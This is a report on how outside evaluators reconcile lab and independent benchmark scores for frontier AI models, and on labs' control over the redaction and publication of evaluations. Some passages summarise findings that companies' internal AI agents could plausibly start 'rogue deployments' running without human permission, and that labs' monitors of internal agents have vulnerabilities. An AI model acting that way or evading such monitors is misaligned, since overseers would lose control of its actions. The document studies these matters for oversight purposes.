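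That evidence often comes from the lab. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, based mainly on the training competition and on what Anthropic had told it.

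Every benchmark score a lab hands over depends on decisions about how to count cheating, refusals and broken tasks. An evaluator that plans to rely on these scores should ask for the scoring rules, the number of runs the lab excluded or rescored, and a random sample of transcripts. It could then rescore the sample under its own rules and see how much the results change.

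## Explaining why the lab's number and the outsider's number differ

Suppose a lab reports that its model scores 70% on a test, and an outside evaluator gets 52%. Differences in the model version, questions, budget, scaffold and scoring could each have caused part of the 18-point gap. To find out how much each contributed, the evaluator can change its setup to match the lab's, one element at a time, and record the score after each change.

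### Swapping one element at a time

The evaluator should start by saving a dated copy of the lab's claim, including footnotes, because published scores can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then restored the original figure by the next day. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because customers could not buy the reasoning level behind the higher score. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run.

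Next, the evaluator should confirm that both sides tested the same model version. If they didn't, and the lab's version is no longer available, part of the gap will stay unexplained even if the evaluator matches everything else.

The swaps come after that. In this invented example, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Setup | Tasks passed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's original test | 130 of 250 | 52% | |
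| With the lab's question set | 108 of 200 | 54% | +2 |
| With the lab's budget | 122 of 200 | 61% | +7 |
| With the lab's scaffold | 134 of 200 | 67% | +6 |
| With the lab's scorer | 136 of 200 | 68% | +1 |
| Lab's reported result | 140 of 200 | 70% | 2 unexplained |

Two of the swaps need no new runs. The lab left out 50 of the 250 tasks, so the evaluator recalculates its own score on the other 200. To match the lab's scorer, it applies the lab's rules to transcripts it has already saved. Swapping the budget or the scaffold usually requires running the model again. If the lab won't share its scaffold, the lab could run the evaluator's scaffold on its own machines and report how far the 70% score falls.

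The budget and scaffold together account for 13 of the 18 points. The 52% figure may still be a good estimate of how the model performs for someone with a small budget and a simple scaffold.

### Why the order of the swaps matters

If the lab's scaffold is good at long tasks, which use many tokens, it would help more when the token budget is large.

| | Outsider's budget | Lab's budget |
|---|---|---|
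| Outsider's scaffold | 54% | 61% |
| Lab's scaffold | 56% | 67% |

If an evaluator changes the budget first, the budget adds 7 points and the scaffold then adds 6. If the evaluator changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 2 points and the budget then adds 11. The total is 13 points either way, but 4 of those points appear only when both elements change.

One solution is to average each element's contribution over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Here it gives the budget 9 points and the scaffold 4. Four elements can be swapped in 24 orders, but the evaluator only has to score 2⁴ = 16 setups. An evaluator without time for all 16 can make the swaps in one order and then in reverse, and report both sets of shares.

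The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction.

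| | Low reasoning effort | Maximum effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 points |
| Provider Adapter | 98.0% | 98.6% | 0.6 points |
| Gain from harness | 80.5 points | 35.9 points | |

If one evaluator had used the Standard harness at low effort and another the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, their scores would have differed by 81.1 points. Effort would appear to account for more than half of that gap if it were raised first, but for almost none of it if the harness were changed first, because the score would already be close to 100% before effort was raised.

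### How sampling error enters

Some of the changes in the invented example may be due to chance. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is nearly five points. That is more than the changes from the questions and the scorer, and not much less than the other two. This standard error doesn't apply to the scorer's change, however, because both sets of rules are applied to the same transcripts. The one-point change comes from two tasks that the rules mark differently, and the evaluator can read both transcripts.

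Comparing results task by task helps with the other possible causes. Suppose the larger budget turned 24 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures. The net gain of 14 tasks is 14 / √34, or 2.4 standard errors, so the budget probably made a real difference. If the new scaffold turned 40 failures into passes and 28 passes into failures, the net gain of 12 tasks is 12 / √68, or 1.5 standard errors. The evaluator would need to run each task several times before claiming that the scaffold mattered.

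The unexplained two-point gap is also uncertain. If we treat the final 68% and the lab's 70% as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in the outsider's favour to 11 in the lab's. The evaluator has no evidence of a remaining gap but can't rule out a substantial one.

### What the safety institutes learned from running the same tests

Government institutes have tried this kind of reconciliation with each other. In the late-2024 exercise that Gringras described, the American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the first scores were 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. After the teams shared their code and logs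 and removed the differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The three teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The F1 score in the table combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
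| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The British and Singaporean prompts differ here only in the worked examples, so the examples may account for about four points. The American team added step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions, and spent extra time tuning its prompts. Separating the effects of those changes on its 9.4-point lead over the UK would require more runs.

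Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on testing in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The third covered AI agents, and its hacking tests came closest to a full set of swaps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models responded when the institutes varied the temperature, token limit, tools, prompts and number of attempts.

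Most of these changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This doesn't contradict the UK institute's finding that larger budgets help on its simulated networks, because these were weaker models on different tasks. One model did worse at high temperatures while the other barely changed. (The detailed results make it Model E that did worse, but the report's closing advice names Model F.)

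Removing a tool had no significant effect on success either, because the models used workarounds, such as running Python through the command line. But without the Python tool, one model used 13 times as many tokens on one set of tasks and the other used 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, removing the tool would probably have lowered scores far more, so tool access and the token limit could interact in the same way as the budget and scaffold in the invented example.

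The environment also caused failures. A keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files and timeouts in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every attempt at another task failed because the test machine could not reach a file that opened in a web browser. An evaluator with a working connection could have got a different score with the same model, scaffold and budget. Repeating each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but going from five to ten attempts reduced it little further, and the confidence intervals stayed wide.

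Some members could not have traced the cause of a gap between results themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated results in the third exercise, but no published record shows that it ran a model.

The network's members now agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that reports should explain methods and uncertainty, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They have not settled how much to share when a full description could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

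### The dispute over o3

The best-known disagreement between a lab and an outsider concerns OpenAI's o3, whose scores are far below those of current models. The Decoder reported that on December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, the test it had commissioned from Epoch AI. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it could use a lot of computation on each problem.

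OpenAI released o3 the following April. On April 18, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. TechCrunch, in a report reprinted by BusinessGhana, noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The dispute was therefore about the higher figure, which had received most of the attention.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI's version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch's had 290. The difference in problems alone probably can't explain the gap. If o3 solved about 45 of the original 180 problems and none of the others, it would still have scored 15 or 16% on the larger set, assuming that set kept all the original problems.

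The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper and more useful in general, so its results could differ from those of the December version.

ARC Prize had tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave the December preview 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed five differences between the versions:

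- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could process images, while the preview handled only text.
- It did not offer the preview's level of compute.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released model on it.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products.

Scoring affected these results too. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. At high effort it returned 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. Counting the missing 63 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard, because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier.

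Epoch had already seen a similar gap with a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath and Epoch measured 11%. In a comment on the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's Elliot Glazer said OpenAI's result came from far longer reasoning than users could get. Compute is therefore a likely cause of the o3 gap too.

The two sides' public statements list the causes of the gap but not how much each contributed. Measuring each contribution would have meant running the December model with ordinary compute, or the released model with the December level of compute, and Epoch could do neither. Epoch can't settle the matter by running o3 on today's FrontierMath either, because corrections in June 2026 raised scores across the board, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes. Epoch now publishes its prompt, tools and token limits, including a hard limit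 of a million tokens per problem, so a future gap would be easier to trace.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute of 2026

A similar dispute in July 2026 ended better. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step.

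OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The 7.8% score seems to come from a different set of games. If so, the difference in games accounts for 5.5 of the 30.5 points between 7.8% and 38.3%, and the two settings account for the other 25. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each setting.

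The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But if Opus 5's score comes from the official leaderboard, the two models played different games and used different harnesses.

ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings open to all API users were fair. He said that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but that this was acceptable if everyone reported the settings and costs clearly. When ARC Prize tested Astra in September, it published results from both harnesses, and it plans to keep doing so. Both sides could keep their numbers because the Standard harness suits comparisons between models and the Provider Adapter suits claims about capability.

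### When the lab doesn't describe its setup

With an open-weight model, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a setup that the lab never described. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified but disclosed neither the full set of tools nor the harness. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 36 points below OpenAI's figure on the public leaderboard, which uses a generic harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in the leaderboard's logs, the model had made 860 calls to apply_patch, an editing tool nobody had given it. It had apparently learned during training to call the tool.

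Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b prompts with no tools defined and recorded which tools it tried to use anyway. Mavrin then built a harness with those tools and the model's original message format. In this harness, the model scored 60.4%, with a 95% interval from 56.2% to 64.8%. At medium reasoning effort it scored 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%.

The match is impressive but not exact. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), while Mavrin used all 500. The other 23 tasks could have moved the score by up to three points. At high effort, Mavrin also retried runs that overflowed the model's memory, which could have raised the score. Mavrin reproduced the smaller model's results, so it is only a good guess that the same changes would close the larger model's gap.

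An outside party may fail to reproduce a model's score even with help from its developers. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenSWE-32B's score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used the published weights, matched the temperature, context length and step limit, and got a harness configuration from the developers. The model scored 44.0%, but they ran only 100 of the 500 tasks. The gap is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if those 100 tasks are typical. If they are unusually hard, running the other 400 could close much of the gap.

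Most published results contain too little information to begin explaining a difference. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record had the minimum details for a re-run. These are the temperature and token limit, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agent tests. At least one required detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every agent result lacked the evaluation plan and run limits.

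For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both labs and outsiders had reported, the labs disclosed 0% of the basic details on average, while the outsiders disclosed 16.6%. Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party, so readers usually have no second number to compare. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

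The study drew on leaderboards and shared databases, so some of the missing details may appear in a footnote or technical report elsewhere. But its minimum is also low, since it doesn't include the hardware or the random seed, and a record could meet it without containing the scaffold's code.

### Reviewing the lab's work instead

Sometimes an outsider can't re-run a test. The work may need equipment only the lab has, or the evidence may be a staff survey. The outsider can still check the lab's methods, data and reasoning.

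METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss. METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, and then questioned the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent.

The review improved the tests. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier version had overstated models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and re-ran all the models. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. METR also asked how often the model had failed because it refused, and OpenAI published results from a version trained not to refuse.

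OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered one of its six urgent requests only partly met. That request was for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the results fell below those thresholds.

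In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff. METR found that the summary counted one missing answer as negative, and one answer is five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

METR's larger objections were that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

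Re-running a benchmark would not have revealed the miscounted answer or the gap in the argument. But a reviewer can't tell what a model would have done with a better scaffold or a larger budget, and may miss a fault that left no trace in the records.

With full logs, a reviewer could do some of the swaps without running the model, such as applying a different scorer, leaving out disputed questions, or estimating the effect of a smaller budget. Seah and colleagues estimated that effect by counting a run as a success only if it had finished within a lower token limit. This method is less reliable when a model adapts its work to the limit.

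These calculations are reliable only if the set of logs is complete. If the lab ran the test five times and supplied only the best run, the score would be too high even if every transcript were genuine. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of all the runs, including abandoned ones.

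## Reviewing, redacting and publishing the findings

The lab usually reads the evaluator's draft before publication. The contract may give the lab only enough time to prepare a reply, or it may let the lab block the report without outsiders ever learning that an evaluation took place.

### Five forms of control

The table runs from the weakest form of control to the strongest. One contract can include several.

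| Form | What the lab can do | Legitimate interest | What a reader may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Read the report shortly before publication | Preparing a reply; fixing a vulnerability before attackers read about it | A mention of a courtesy draft; a detailed reply from the lab the same day |
| Fact-checking | Suggest corrections, which the evaluator can reject | Accuracy about systems that only the lab's staff know well | Thanks to the lab for its comments; a list of changes |
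| Redaction | Remove non-public information | Protecting trade secrets, security details and staff privacy | Blacked-out passages; claims without figures; a statement about redactions |
| Approval of the text | Block publication until it accepts the wording, conclusions included | Checking for legal problems | Usually nothing, unless the evaluator describes the terms |
| Withdrawal | Leave before publication | Limiting the risk of joining an untested process | Usually nothing; sometimes a gap in a regular series |

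Fact-checking by the lab can turn into editing. The lab may ask to change "likely" to "plausible" and call it a clarification, and a tired evaluator may agree. Requiring the lab's approval is the hardest form of review to justify, because redaction already protects secrets and a lawyer who sees a legal problem can ask to remove a particular sentence.

Redactions can be fairly harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

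*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers made small changes after its comments but changed no conclusions. The veto could still have influenced their first draft, and no record of edits would show that.

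### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

The process had five stages.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about the model's abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
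2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, adding its own tests of public models and other published evidence.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after their comments, but it did not need their approval.

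METR called the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, since earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval. But in June, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol again needed OpenAI's approval.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and they could leave silently at any time before they first approved any of that information for publication. Because that approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then left. Four companies finished the process, and readers can't tell whether any others started it.

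METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. The finding is uncomfortable for all four companies, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, so readers would not learn which company had the weakest safeguards.

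METR acknowledged that its working relationships affected the design of the process, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions, such as how often it objected to a redaction. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It nevertheless wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

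A careful evaluator would drop many weak or marginal claims, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. Readers can't check this without seeing what it dropped. Letting companies exit silently is easier to defend, because the process had no precedent and some companies might have refused to join otherwise. That justification gets weaker each time the process is repeated, because companies then know what to expect. METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

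### The assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Later in the year METR studied one company in much more depth. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

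The team saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and staffing figures and surveys. It also held about fifteen interviews and learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

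Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs move faster.

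This is a better reason than most for secrecy, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

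Readers can still examine the main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models.

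| Analysis | Estimated speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can repeat part of this work with public data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models' scores make this explanation hard to defend. Outsiders can't re-run the internal models, so this part of the argument rests on Anthropic's measurements.

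They can check even less of the case for the 80% figure or for METR's finding that no clear bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all have pointed one way.

The access did reveal how close to two Anthropic's estimate was, which its public report had obscured. In August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

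### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

METR now opens such reports with a redaction summary statement, a short note on what the lab could remove and whether any removals mattered. For the Anthropic assessment, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

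| METR report (2026) | The labs' power over publication | METR's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymise non-public information; leave silently | No important redactions except where noted in the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto publication; redact anything | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |
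| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, November | Redact non-public information | The report describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

Anthropic removed nothing in October, when it had a veto, but removed a great deal in November under a narrower power. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whereas the November team had seen far more that was worth hiding. Readers therefore need to know what the lab actually removed as well as what it was allowed to remove.

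The evaluator largely decides what counts as "important". In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies had removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mention these individually. A report can therefore lose much of its detail even when the evaluator states that nothing important is missing.

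A redaction statement also won't reveal evidence that a lab left out of its own report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on specific redactions, but the report's argument relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. In October 2025, METR had been able to compare redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage, and it judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

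### The argument for capture

Capture is the drift of an evaluator's choices toward the interests of the lab it depends on. It can happen without threats or dishonesty. The argument that outside AI evaluators are prone to it goes like this:

1. Evaluators need access that only the labs can give.
2. The labs can grant or end that access at will.
3. An unfavourable finding makes future access less likely.
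4. Evaluators know this, so their judgement leans toward the lab.

Whether an outside evaluator needs the developer to grant access depends on the model. METR's page for *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, so METR could test them without the companies' involvement.

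*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concentrates on the second premise. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is right, and it is the main difference between METR and a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. Amodei's public promise makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to shut evaluators out altogether, but replacing one evaluator with another would be much less embarrassing.

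The third premise has less direct support. In August 2026, three months after METR published its critical review, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. One case can't settle the matter, especially as public pressure on the labs was growing. But the argument only requires evaluators to fear that labs might punish critics, whether or not labs do.

The best evidence for the last premise is METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR said its relationships had affected its judgement calls. One reader commented beneath the summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Personal ties may add to the effect. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step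 aside under the rules for financial auditors.

The argument gives good reason to think that evaluators favor labs in their tone, their choice of details and how hard they resist redactions, but it doesn't show that the evaluators' main conclusions are wrong.

### How far the replies go

Concern for its reputation should discourage an evaluator from being too lenient, because a lab gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes. But this only works if critics can tell when a report is too lenient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible, so that outsiders can spot poor work and labs can't get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. The more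 a lab redacts, the less an evaluator's reputation depends on the quality of the report.

Disclosure also helps, and Gyges praises METR's candour. But a reader who learns that METR left out unflattering claims cannot tell how much to adjust for them. Disclosure is more useful when it is specific, as with the table of withheld evidence in November.

Outside funding takes away the motive to please a paying customer, but it can't buy access.

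Several evaluators could offer better protection against omitted findings than one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. Suppose three evaluators examine the same question, and each has a 20% chance of leaving out an awkward finding. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three omit it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If their decisions all depend on whether they expect the lab to resent the finding, the chance could be close to 20%. The lab also picks all the evaluators, and those with different specialities may never examine the same question.

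The strongest reply to the charge that METR has become a mouthpiece for the labs is that it publishes criticism of them. Besides its May review of Anthropic, METR has reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and it has criticised the limits of the data OpenAI supplied after the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

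In both of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, in May and November, METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right both times. But criticising an argument also strains a working relationship less than telling a lab that its model is too dangerous to use, and METR's published reports can't show how it would act if it had to say that.

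### An invented example of silent withdrawal

Published reports may also understate criticism of a lab, because some unfavourable findings are never published. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments of a lab's models, four of them unfavourable, and the lab silently withdraws from two of those four before publication. The public then sees eight reports, two of them unfavourable.

| | Assessments | Unfavourable | Share |
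|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Published | 8 | 2 | 25% |

More assessments wouldn't correct this bias. If evaluators completed 100, with 40 unfavourable, and the lab withdrew from 20 of those 40, the public would still see 20 unfavourable reports out of 80, or 25% instead of 40%. This could happen even if every published report were accurate and the evaluators had resisted every attempt to soften the wording.

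Suppose a second lab also has four unfavourable results in ten and lets evaluators publish them all. Its published record is 40% unfavourable. This makes it look worse than the first lab, although the two did equally well, and gives it a reason to start withdrawing too.

If evaluators could report only that two assessments had ended without publication, readers would know that between two and four of the ten, or 20 to 40%, were unfavourable. They might reasonably suspect that the figure was closer to 40%, though labs can also withdraw for innocent reasons, such as cancelling a model.

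### Clauses to seek

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it signs, especially if the lab has already promised the public an outside assessment. These clauses would let readers see most of the control described above without exposing a lab's secrets.

- **The right to state the terms.** The evaluator can publish what the lab was able to read, change, remove or stop, including powers that it did not use.
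- **The right to say that something is missing.** The evaluator can disclose that the lab removed material, describe it in general terms, and say whether any conclusion depended on it.
- **Limits on redaction.** The lab can remove only non-public information of agreed kinds, such as training methods or security details, and gives a written reason each time. It can't redact a conclusion or rewrite a sentence to make it sound milder.
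- **A deadline.** If the lab hasn't responded within, say, ten working days, the evaluator can publish. Without a deadline, a slow legal department has a veto.
- **A second reader.** Another qualified body can read the full version and say publicly whether the redacted one is a fair summary, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. Mowshowitz supports a stronger remedy, a subpoena from Congress for the full assessment and Anthropic's other evidence.
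- **An end date for secrecy.** The evaluator can restore redacted passages after a fixed period unless the lab shows that they are still sensitive.
- **The right to report a withdrawal.** The evaluator can name the lab and say when it left, without revealing the findings. If the lab refuses, the evaluator can ask to publish a yearly count of the assessments it began and the reports it released. A count across several labs would not identify the one that left, but readers would at least know that reports were missing.

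## Judging whether an evaluation was independent

People call many kinds of evaluation "independent", from a government institute's own tests to a review that a lab commissioned and approved. Adan and colleagues set a demanding definition with three conditions:

1. The evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the lab or from whoever supplies their computers, data or model access.
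2. They can run the tests and repeat them.
3. Their institution can keep assessing models over time.

Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary. They also distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests need. An evaluator has full infrastructure authority only if no supplier can withdraw those resources at will, so a philanthropic grant counts fully toward it and free API credits count partly.

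Design authority has two levels. An evaluator with "framework authority" sets the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. One with "content authority" only contributes tasks or data under someone else's rules. Kenya's institute mostly had content authority when it wrote tasks for the international network's exercise on AI agents. Other institutes had built the automated graders, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice grading mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders. An outside expert who writes questions for a lab to run and score is in much the same position.

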